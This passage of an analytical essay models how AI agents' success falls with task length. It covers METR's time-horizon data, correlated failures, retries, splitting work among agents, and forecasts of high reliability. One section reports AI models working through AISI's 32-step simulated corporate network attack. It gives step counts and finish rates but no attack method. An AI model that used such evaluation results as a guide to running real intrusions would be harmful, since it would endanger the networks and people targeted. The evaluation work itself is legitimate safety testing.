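In METR's original suite, task length accounts for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. Much of that comes from the difference between tasks that take seconds and all the others. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested on both these short tasks and the longer HCAST tasks, those from GPT-4 onwards completed at least 97% of the short tasks but only 23% to 58% of the HCAST tasks.

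Kwa and colleagues also measured whether different models succeed at the same tasks, and found an average correlation of 0.71 between two models' success rates (about 0.73 in the main text). Length alone would produce much of this, since every model does better on short tasks. To remove that effect, they predicted each success rate from the model's ability and the task's length, then divided the difference between the actual and predicted rates by the predicted rate. A model that completes a task 30% of the time when the predicted rate is 10% has an excess success rate of 2. The correlation between models' excess rates was 0.38, whereas it would be close to zero if only length, ability and chance mattered.

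The 0.38 correlation is a rough measure of shared difficulty. The excess can't fall below −1 but can rise far above 1, so unexpected successes on long tasks count much more than unexpected failures on short ones. Chance variation in about eight runs per task also lowers the correlation. A positive correlation is consistent with random draws, because two models that attempt the same task face the same subtasks.

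Task families are better evidence that tasks are not random draws. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. Performance within a family is correlated, so Kwa and colleagues give each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. Nine crossword tasks count as much as three unrelated tasks. The formula is a convention, not an estimate of the correlation, but an evaluator would have no reason to weight tasks this way if each were drawn independently from one pool.

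To study why some tasks are harder than others of the same length, the researchers also scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 properties it had, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or no way to check an answer before submitting it. On HCAST tasks, each additional property lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points from what the task's length predicted. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

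The relative difference in success rates grows with task length. Suppose an agent completes half of the one-hour tasks of average messiness, and about 30% of those with two or three more of the messiness properties. If the hazard is constant within each group, the agent completes 6% of four-hour tasks of average messiness and 0.8% of the messier ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain in both directions. Messy tasks also tend to be long, so the length curve may already include part of the effect. But the researchers chose properties they expected to trouble AI models, which would exaggerate the effect. The tasks also covered a narrow range of messiness, with 3.2 of the 16 properties on average and never more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Progress was about equally fast on messier and less messy tasks. Between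 January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves of the suite.

Success on individual tasks can depart much further from what their length suggests. Among the issues from METR's own code, three took a maintainer five minutes each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one in all five runs but failed all 11 runs of another, which required simple comments in ten Python files. Contractors' times don't explain the difference either, since these two issues took them 69 and 93 minutes.

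In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the prompt less specific. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With only about 100 runs in total, chance could account for the improvement. Still, the misleading name caused many of the failures on the original task, and counting subtasks would not have predicted them.

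### Patterns in the leftover errors

In a short talk, *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Cozmin Ududec (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described two patterns in the errors left over from METR's curves. He calculated how correlated each pair of models' errors were across tasks, and found groups of models with similar errors. He then did the same for every pair of tasks, and found groups of tasks on which the same models did better or worse than predicted.

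To explain these patterns, he began with the chain rule and rewrote its product of conditional probabilities, Pᵢ for step i, as the exponential of a sum:

S = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ = exp(−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)), where sᵢ = −ln Pᵢ

The quantity sᵢ is called the surprisal of step i. A step with a 98% chance of success has a surprisal of about 0.02. The surprisals of fifty such steps add up to 1.01, so if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is exp(−1.01), or about 36%.

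The assumptions come in when Ududec describes how the sum grows. In his model, it is roughly a power of the task's length, multiplied by one factor for the AI model and another for the task:

log(sum of surprisals) = model effect + α × log(length) + task effect + noise

This is the constant-hazard model if α is 1 and all the task effects are zero. With task effects, it has the same form, apart from the noise, as Zhao's model, in which every task has its own difficulty.

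When Ududec fitted this statistical model to METR's data, the pattern between AI models disappeared but the pattern between tasks remained. The disappearance is not strong evidence for dividing tasks into steps. The task effect lets a task be unusually hard for every AI model, which is one of the main ways AI models can make similar errors, and a statistical model without steps could include the same effect.

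The remaining pattern is harder to reconcile with random draws. METR's errors would show some grouping of tasks even if tasks differed only in overall difficulty. For instance, on two unusually hard tasks, weak models fail as predicted while stronger models fail unexpectedly, so the errors on the two tasks rise and fall together. Task effects should account for most of that grouping, but they cannot account for one model being better at cybersecurity and another at machine learning, because no single difficulty per task describes both models.

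This kind of specialisation changes the estimate for a longer project. Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks in one field and 20% in another, for an overall rate of 50%. Squaring the overall rate gives an estimate of 25% for two-hour projects. If each project stays within one field, chosen at random, the agent completes 34%, the average of 0.8² and 0.2². If each project needs an hour of both, it completes 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

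Ududec presented this as early work and gave no fitted values. He was not sure why the pattern between tasks remained, and said the model might still be misspecified. The pattern could also come from how METR selected its tasks, so another analyst would need to check whether the groups match METR's task families.

He also raised the puzzle of why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, when 80% success seems a much stricter standard. Kwa and colleagues put the doubling times at 207 and 204 days. The two horizons would grow at the same rate under any success curve that keeps its shape as models improve, because the ratio between them stays fixed. The similar doubling times are therefore not evidence for independent subtasks over the alternatives.

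### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Most software tasks have no agreed number of steps, but AISI's cybersecurity test The Last Ones has 32, to be completed in sequence. It simulates an attack on a company network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs.

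If every step has the same chance p of success and a run ends at the first failure, the average number of completed steps is

p × (1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

This equals 16 when p is about 95.3%. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 0.953³², or about 22%. But Opus 4.6 never completed all 32. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in three of its ten runs.

Zero completions in ten runs is not clear evidence against the prediction, because it would happen about 9% of the time if the true rate were 22%. The average of 16 steps is also imprecise. Under the constant-rate model, a ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.6 steps. Moving the average by that much in either direction changes the predicted completion rate to 11% or 35%.

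Another way to calculate the rate is to divide failures by attempted steps, as is usual when estimating a hazard. Ten runs that complete an average of 16 steps before failing contain 160 completed steps and ten failed ones, so the failure rate is 10/170, or 5.9% per step. At that rate, 14% of runs would be expected to finish. If the rate were constant, the two methods would agree over many runs.

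| Model | Average steps completed | Finishes predicted from the average | Finishes predicted from the failure count | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 14% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 46% | 37% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than a constant rate predicts, as expected if the late steps are harder. But the differences could be due to chance, so the test neither confirms nor rejects a constant rate.

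The scoring and the token limit add more uncertainty. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe the score as the proportion of the 32 steps completed, which shows where a run stopped only if the agent cannot skip steps. Each run was also limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that models continued to make progress up to that limit, so some runs may have ended because they ran out of tokens rather than because the agent failed a step. If all runs advance at about the same pace, a limit that stops them near the middle prevents any from finishing, however reliable the agent is.

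Later results included more finishes. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten (The Decoder had earlier reported two of ten for GPT-5.5). These counts alone can't test the constant-rate model, because each can be matched by choosing a suitable success rate per step. For example, a rate of 98.4% per step gives six finishes in ten.

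A list of the step at which each run stopped would be far more useful. If the rate were constant, runs would stop all along the chain. About 21% of Opus 4.6's runs would end before completing five steps, and 38% before completing ten. A fixed obstacle would stop most runs at the same place. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 may have met one. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An agent that stopped at step 11 in every run would never finish, whereas one with a constant rate and the same average progress would finish about 8% of the time. AISI cautions that average progress does not show whether a model stalls because it lacks a cybersecurity skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

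AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks allow a stronger test, because the same models attempted both these and the 20-hour task. AISI estimates that six of the shorter tasks take eight to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt. If GPT-5.5's true success rate at ten hours is only 90%, a constant hazard predicts 81% at 20 hours. An agent with an 81% success rate would finish three or fewer of ten runs less than one time in a thousand. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, even though it had 40 times as many tokens per run as on the shorter tasks.

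GLM-5.2 also did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the long simulation. Two agents with the same success rate on short tasks can therefore progress to different points in a long one. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of attack scenarios from the AI security company Irregular, is based on a similar observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or fix errors they caused themselves.

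Difficulty combining steps is only one possible explanation. The Last Ones is a single task and could be hard for its length. The newer Mythos Preview finished AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in only three of ten runs, compared with six for The Last Ones. Many of the human times are also estimates, including most of those for the six longest of the shorter tasks. Separating the difficulty of combining steps from ordinary differences between tasks would take many long simulations.

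### How well length predicts success in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. For benchmarks with results on individual tasks or on groups of easy and hard tasks, METR could estimate how strongly success depends on task length. It rejected the time horizon as a measure for a benchmark if doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models.

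That requirement is much weaker than a constant hazard, under which the factor is at least 2. The average on METR's software suite is about 1.8. A benchmark can therefore have a meaningful time horizon even though no single failure rate fits it.

| Benchmark | Type of task | How well length predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Strongly |
| METR's original suite | Software and research | Clearly, for weak and strong models |
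| Mock AIME | Mathematics contests | Similarly for weak and strong models |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | Apparently well for GPT-4 Turbo, weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Hardly at all (by length of video) |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Not significantly for o1 (by price of the job) |
| OSWorld, WebArena | Using a computer or a website | Not tested |

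Assuming a constant failure rate per minute of video can greatly underestimate accuracy on questions about long videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, accuracy on a video 15 times as long would be 0.817¹⁵, or about 5%. METR suspects that the number of steps doesn't grow with the length of the video, since the questions are often about equally long. People can also skip through a video, so its length doesn't show how long a person would take to answer.

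Irrelevant footage does not seem to be the explanation. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero.

A strong relation between task length and success does not prove that subtasks are independent. METR suspects that hard LiveCodeBench problems differ from easy ones in more than length. If the hard ones need cleverer ideas, success can fall steeply as the time humans need rises, even when the number of subtasks stays the same.

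The SWE-Lancer result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that random combination works well enough in software, because SWE-Lancer's jobs resemble other realistic programming tasks. The evidence is indirect, since a job's price may not reflect the work involved. Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and that he still did not know why it failed to predict success.

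METR's time horizons for computer use can't test the independence approximation, because METR had only overall benchmark scores. It assumed that success fell with task length as it does on the software suite, then found the horizon that matched each score. METR lists task-by-task results for OSWorld and WebArena first among the data it would like to have. For self-driving, METR used a different method, based on the time between failures. This gives an average failure rate, but an analyst who uses it to predict success on a long drive still has to assume that failures don't cluster, for example in bad weather.

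AISI has since extended the method to cybersecurity by estimating time horizons for its shorter tasks, with over a third of the human times measured. These tasks are too short to show how sharply the latest models' reliability would fall on longer ones, so the results don't establish which curve applies in cybersecurity.

### Using a rate from one domain in another

METR estimated time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, mathematics and science questions, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use. Suppose an agent's horizon is 100 minutes in software and two minutes in computer use. Assuming a constant hazard, its predicted chance of completing a ten-minute job in a graphical interface is 93% at the software rate but 3% at the computer-use rate.

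Much of the gap may come from mouse control. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they observed to inaccurate mouse clicks. None of the tasks in METR's software suite requires a mouse, so the failure rate measured there does not reflect clicking errors.

Many jobs combine domains, and a small part in a weak domain can decide the outcome. With the same two horizons, an hour of work that includes five minutes in a graphical interface has a success rate of

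2^(−(55/100 + 5/2)) = 12%

while the software rate applied to the whole hour gives 66%. The analyst should at least estimate such parts separately. Adding up the two hazards still assumes that they are independent.

The slope of the success curve doesn't carry over reliably either. METR tested its method by applying the software slope to LiveCodeBench, where it knew the actual slope was much steeper. This greatly overestimated o4-mini's horizon, because with the shallower slope, the model's high overall score implied that it could do very long tasks.

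Even within software, a rate depends on the tasks and on whose time the evaluator measures. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon for Claude 3 Opus of 6.4 minutes on their own suite but only 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, they estimated 39 minutes on their suite and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. The researchers assigned 3.9 minutes to its easiest group of tasks, but four of these tasks took their contractors 33 minutes on average. Underestimating the human time for easy tasks shortens the estimated horizon of weak models most, because they succeed mainly on those tasks.

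The token budget also affects success rates. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets well above the usual ones. Success kept rising at these larger budgets in cybersecurity, terminal-based tasks, advanced mathematics and expert-level questions, but rose less on some other benchmarks. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, because without a limit the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate one. A success rate measured under a tight limit may therefore depend as much on the budget as on the domain.

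Mistakes are also more serious in some domains than in others. Kwa and colleagues note that a single mistake has serious consequences in very few of their tasks, so a failure rate fitted to those tasks leaves out many errors that the agent could correct. When such errors can't be corrected, as when a payment goes to the wrong account, they make the task fail, so the fitted rate is too low.

For many kinds of work, there is no direct evidence of how success depends on task length. METR notes that its comparison leaves out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Kwa and colleagues expect horizons to differ in research mathematics, computational biology and law, but did not measure them. Most projects lasting months also require cooperation with other people or agents, and their tasks involve none. There is little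 evidence on physical work, though in a note Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

An analyst who needs an estimate in such a domain can start by testing an agent on a few tasks at each of two lengths. If the agent completes half of the one-hour tasks, a constant hazard predicts 6% success on four-hour tasks, while a relation as weak as the one for videos predicts about 43%. With one run per task, about ten tasks at each length are enough to make that difference twice its standard error.

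## Deciding when correlations change a forecast

An evaluator can apply a success rate to similar tasks of the same length without assuming anything about their subtasks. The independence assumption matters when someone uses that rate to predict something else, such as the date when agents will be highly reliable, the value of another attempt, the performance of a team of agents, or the outcome of a much longer project.

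### The trend in the 50% horizon

Forecasts of the 50% horizon barely depend on whether subtasks are assumed to be independent, because curves fitted to the same results nearly agree at 50%. In Barry's refits of METR's data, reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 35% drop delays any milestone by about two and a half months. The doubling time also gets slightly longer, because the newest models' horizons fell most. If the newest horizon is 35% lower and the horizon from two years earlier is unchanged, a four-month doubling time becomes about four and a half months.

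Changing the tasks made little difference either. When METR moved to its larger task suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the new trend still used the old estimates for the earliest models.

Correlation has more effect on the uncertainty of a single horizon estimate, because an analyst who treats repeated runs or similar tasks as independent will report too narrow an interval. The intervals are already wide. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), which covers about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling.

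Whether the trend will continue is a separate question. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The estimate also depends on unreleased models, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, concedes that the public models alone could fit one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate.

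The cause of an agent's failures also affects how far the horizon can grow. If an agent has even a small fixed chance h of an unrecoverable error at each subtask, its half-life can't exceed about 0.69/h subtasks. If it fails only because it can't do some kinds of subtask, the limit disappears once it learns them all. A forecaster who expects the horizon to become infinite at some date assumes that chance errors will disappear or become recoverable.

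### The date of high reliability

Ord considers 99% reliability necessary for much useful work. In *Three hazards under one horizon*, a preprint from October 2026, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that forecasts of when agents will reach that level depend heavily on the choice of curve. According to the subtitle, the 50% trend "barely depends" on which account of failure is right, but every high-reliability forecast does. In Zhao's summary, Mahendrakar treats the constant hazard, the error rate per step and the log-logistic curve as compatible descriptions of one dataset at different levels. For example, an agent's error rate per step could rise during a run while repairs kept the hazard of the whole task constant, and differences between tasks could still produce a log-logistic curve for the suite.

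The calculation needs only the ratio between two horizons. If the 50% horizon doubles every D months and the curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon reaches any given length

D × log₂(50% horizon / 99% horizon)

months after the 50% horizon does. The table gives the delay for several standards of reliability with D = 4.

| Standard | Exponential | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
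|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 8 months | 10 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 11 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| 99% | 24 | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| 99.9% | 38 | 40 | 48 | 63 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison between the log-logistic and Weibull curves, because the curves in those columns are equally steep at the 50% horizon. Their forecasts differ by just over a month at 80% and by nine months at 99%.

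The four-month doubling time is rounded. With the 3.6 months that Faisal cites from METR's November 2026 update, the 99% delays would be 22 months for the exponential, 24 for the log-logistic with β = 1 and 37 for the Weibull. With METR's 196-day doubling time, they would be 39, 43 and 66 months. The choice of doubling time therefore affects the delay about as much as the choice of curve.

Suppose the 50% horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when agents will complete eight-hour tasks 99% of the time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the exponential gives February 2028, the log-logistic with β = 1 gives April 2028, and the Weibull gives June 2029. The Weibull forecast implies a 50% horizon of about 9,300 hours by that date, more than four years of full-time work. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, all three dates move by four months.

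These dates are based on a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the 99% delay would be 19 months under the exponential and 26 under the Weibull. The gap between the curves would shrink from 16 months to seven.

They also assume that the curve keeps its shape. If the Weibull's κ rose from 0.6 to 0.7 by the time the 99% horizon reached the required length, the wait would be about six months shorter. The wait could also be longer, because the 99% horizon may not keep pace with the 50% horizon. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that gains in reliability lag behind gains in accuracy. This is only indirect evidence, because the paper defines reliability broadly, to include consistent behaviour, stability when conditions change, well-calibrated confidence and limits on the harm from failures, and its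 result doesn't measure the slope of a success curve.

Data from real work suggest the same thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover four months at one company, and the trend for real work may differ from the trend for benchmark tasks at every success rate. Forecasts of real work should start from data on that work where they exist.

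### Repeated attempts and their cost

If an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, ten attempts at a task produce at least one success 89% of the time. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts produce at least one success only 20% of the time. The correlation between attempts determines where an agent falls between these extremes.

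The next table assumes that success rates vary between tasks according to a beta distribution with a mean of 20%. In the last column, the agent tries each task until it succeeds or has failed ten times.

| Correlation between runs | Success within 2 attempts | Within 5 | Within 10 | Attempts paid for per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 67% | 89% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 48% | 60% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 23% | 27% | 30% | 26 |
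| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 41 |

An analyst who assumes independence would budget for five attempts per success in every row. With perfect correlation, the agent uses one attempt on each task it can do and ten on each task it can't. It averages 8.2 attempts per task and succeeds on one task in five, so each success takes an average of 41 attempts.

Measured results lie between the extremes. In the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, when DeepSWE-preview failed a task, at least one of four more attempts succeeded about 28% of the time. If all tasks had been equally hard, that figure would have been 81%. For Devstral-2, the corresponding figures are 35% and 98%.

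Khanal and colleagues cite an older example from τ-bench, a test of agents that talk to simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs and completed 25% of tasks in all eight runs. If every task were equally hard, it would have completed 2% in all eight. If success rates followed a beta distribution across tasks, these figures would imply a correlation of about 0.42 between runs of the same task, and the agent would succeed at least once in eight runs on about 91% of tasks. The 91% estimate depends on the assumed distribution, because the chance of eight successes is little affected by the tasks on which the agent usually fails.

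The value of another attempt depends on how often the agent has already failed. If S is the average success rate and ρ is the correlation between runs, the chance of success after one failure is S × (1 − ρ), whatever the distribution of success rates. With a beta distribution, the chance after j failures is

S × (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ + jρ)

Suppose an attempt costs $50, including the time to check it, and a success is worth $600. Another attempt is worth paying for if it has more than an 8.3% chance of success. If S is 20% and ρ is 0, the chance stays at 20% however many attempts have failed, so another attempt is always worth paying for. If ρ is 0.3, the manager should stop after four failures, when the chance falls to 7.4%. If ρ is 0.8, the manager should stop after one failure, which reduces the chance to 4%.

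All of this assumes that somebody can recognise a success. Suppose the checker accepts every correct result but also one in ten wrong ones. If the agent is right 20% of the time, 71% of accepted results are correct after a single attempt. Retrying until the checker accepts a result leaves that share unchanged if attempts are independent. But if the agent always succeeds on one-fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, allowing up to ten attempts at each task gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. Only 28% of accepted results are then correct, so retries make the output worse as well as more expensive.

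METR has also compared the cost of work by agents and people on a problem without a pass-or-fail result: speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each agent run could cost up to $10,000, and METR estimated the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as an agent for the same money. That budget ranged from nothing to $3,300 across the six AI models, and above it people were cheaper. Repeating earlier mistakes in later attempts would lower the returns from larger budgets, but the agents may also have used up the easy improvements. METR calls its estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 per 1% speedup, very uncertain.

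### Dividing work among agents

The argument against dividing a task among fresh agents is that each one restarts at the riskiest point. In the earlier example with κ = 0.6, dividing the task reduced the success rate from 20% to 6%, but that figure holds only if the decline in hazard occurs entirely within each task.

Zhao's model makes it possible to test this argument with other assumptions. If difficulty belongs to the task as a whole and each stage is an equal share of it, dividing the task among m fresh agents has the same effect as multiplying its length by

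m^((1 − k)/k)

where k is the within-task shape. The next table applies this to a task four times as long as the 50% horizon, on a log-logistic curve with β = 0.8.

| Hazard within a task | One agent | Four fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 25% | 20% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 25% | 25% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 25% | 36% |

Even with a falling hazard, the loss is modest because the same differences between tasks affect both the single agent and the team. Repeated runs of METR's tasks give no clear evidence of a falling hazard, and for some frontier models they suggest a k above 1. But that may mean only that longer tasks require more expertise. In that case, every fresh agent would need the same expertise, and the gain in the last row would disappear.

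Dividing a task also lets a manager check each stage and retry only the part that failed, so a fair comparison must allow retries for both the team and the single agent. The next table again uses the case least favourable to division, with κ = 0.6 and no differences between tasks. The task is again four times as long as the 50% horizon, attempts are independent, and the check after each stage always finds errors.

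| Attempts allowed | Whole task, constant hazard | Whole task, falling hazard | Four checked stages, either hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 37% | 32% |
| 3 | 18% | 49% | 59% |

Dividing the task into stages works better than attempting it whole if at least two attempts are allowed under a constant hazard, or at least three under a falling hazard. Four stages with three attempts each take no more work than three attempts at the whole task, and usually less, because a stage isn't repeated once it passes.

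Correlation can remove this gain too. If a fresh copy of the same model fails the same stage every time, dividing the task only shows the manager where the obstacle is. A different model or a person may then be more useful than another copy. Handoffs can also cause failures. If the next agent misses something essential in 5% of handoffs, three handoffs reduce the success rate by about 14%. But a fresh agent also starts with a shorter context that contains none of the previous agent's mistakes, which helps models that do worse with long contexts or after earlier mistakes.

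### Projects far longer than any tested task

A project that takes a person six months contains about 1,000 hours of work. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the exponential gives one chance in 34 million of completing it. The Weibull with κ = 0.6 gives 0.8%, and the equally steep log-logistic gives 6.5%. No current test can show directly which figure is most accurate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its expanded suite as nearly saturated, and the longer tasks METR has added since are still far shorter than six months.

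A very long project can also fail in ways that don't show up in a short task. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lists four limits that a long run exceeds: the amount of text the model can read at once, the lifetime of a single process or session, the time between checks by the person in charge, and the time between failures of the components the agent depends on. A one-hour task may stay within all four, so its success rate doesn't measure how well the agent recovers after losing its context or restarting on another machine.

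Suppose an agent has a half-life of 250 hours on tasks that fit within one context. If its hazard rate is constant, it has a 25% chance of completing a 500-hour project. If the context must be replaced 20 times during the project, and each replacement has a 2% chance of losing an essential decision, the chance falls to 17%. The original estimate is too high even if these losses are independent of one another and of every other error, because none of the test tasks required replacing the context.

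Planning makes subtasks more dependent on each other because one decision affects many of them. Short test tasks usually come with that decision already made, for example when the instructions name the file format or library to use. In a long project, the agent has to choose, and its choice can make dozens of later subtasks easier or cause them to fail together. As with any other shared cause, multiplying the average success rates of these subtasks will usually underestimate the chance of completing the project. But measuring those rates on tasks that come with a good plan will overestimate it, because the agent may never produce that plan itself.

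Coordination between parts can make the hazard rise with a project's length. A project of ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, and one of 40 parts has 780. If each pair has a 0.1% chance of a fatal conflict, the project with ten parts has a 96% chance of avoiding every conflict, but the one with 40 has only a 46% chance. A constant hazard fitted to the smaller project would predict 84% for the larger one. Good design reduces the problem by limiting which parts affect one another. If each of the 40 parts interacts with only three others, only 60 pairs can conflict, and the chance of avoiding every conflict rises to 94%.

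Long projects also offer more opportunities to notice and repair mistakes, and they rarely have a single pass-or-fail result. Lee points out that real tasks often connect to other tasks, depend on other people and have goals that change. A manager might drop a feature that the agent cannot build and still count the project as a success. A curve fitted to tasks of a few hours therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the chance of success in a six-month project. A forecaster can learn more by testing how the agent handles the first planning stage, a change of requirements and a restart from saved notes than by refining the curve.

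### A decision procedure

1. **State what is being predicted.** The average number of successes in a batch of tasks needs no assumption about independence. The chance that all of them succeed, or that at least one does, depends heavily on it. So does the date at which an agent reaches 99% reliability.

2. **Find out how the rate was measured.** A rate fitted to whole tasks already includes repairs and short-range correlation between subtasks. A rate from single steps or separately tested stages doesn't include all of these effects. The evaluator should also check whether the test tasks resemble the intended work and whether each has more than one run.

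3. **Measure the extrapolation.** Near the tested lengths and close to 50% success, the choice of curve matters little. If the task is more than about four times as long as the agent's 50% horizon, or the required success rate is above 90%, the forecaster should calculate the answer with at least an exponential, a log-logistic and a Weibull curve and report the range.

4. **Name the correlation that would reverse the decision, and test for it.** For a retry, this is correlation between runs of the same task. For a team of agents, it is a weakness that all the copies share, and for a long project, a planning error that affects many parts. If no plausible value would change the decision, the simple product is good enough.

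Suppose a company wants an agent to move 30 internal services to a new platform, and the agent has succeeded at 80% of similar jobs. The company can expect about 24 successes whether or not the jobs are independent. The chance that all 30 succeed is 0.1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 80% if one shared cause decides them all. If the company needs every service to work, it should find out why jobs fail before relying on either figure.

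A few reruns would also show whether to pay for retries. If attempts are independent and every service is equally hard, three services that failed once will all fail again only 0.8% of the time. If all three do, the company should look for a shared obstacle before it buys a third attempt.
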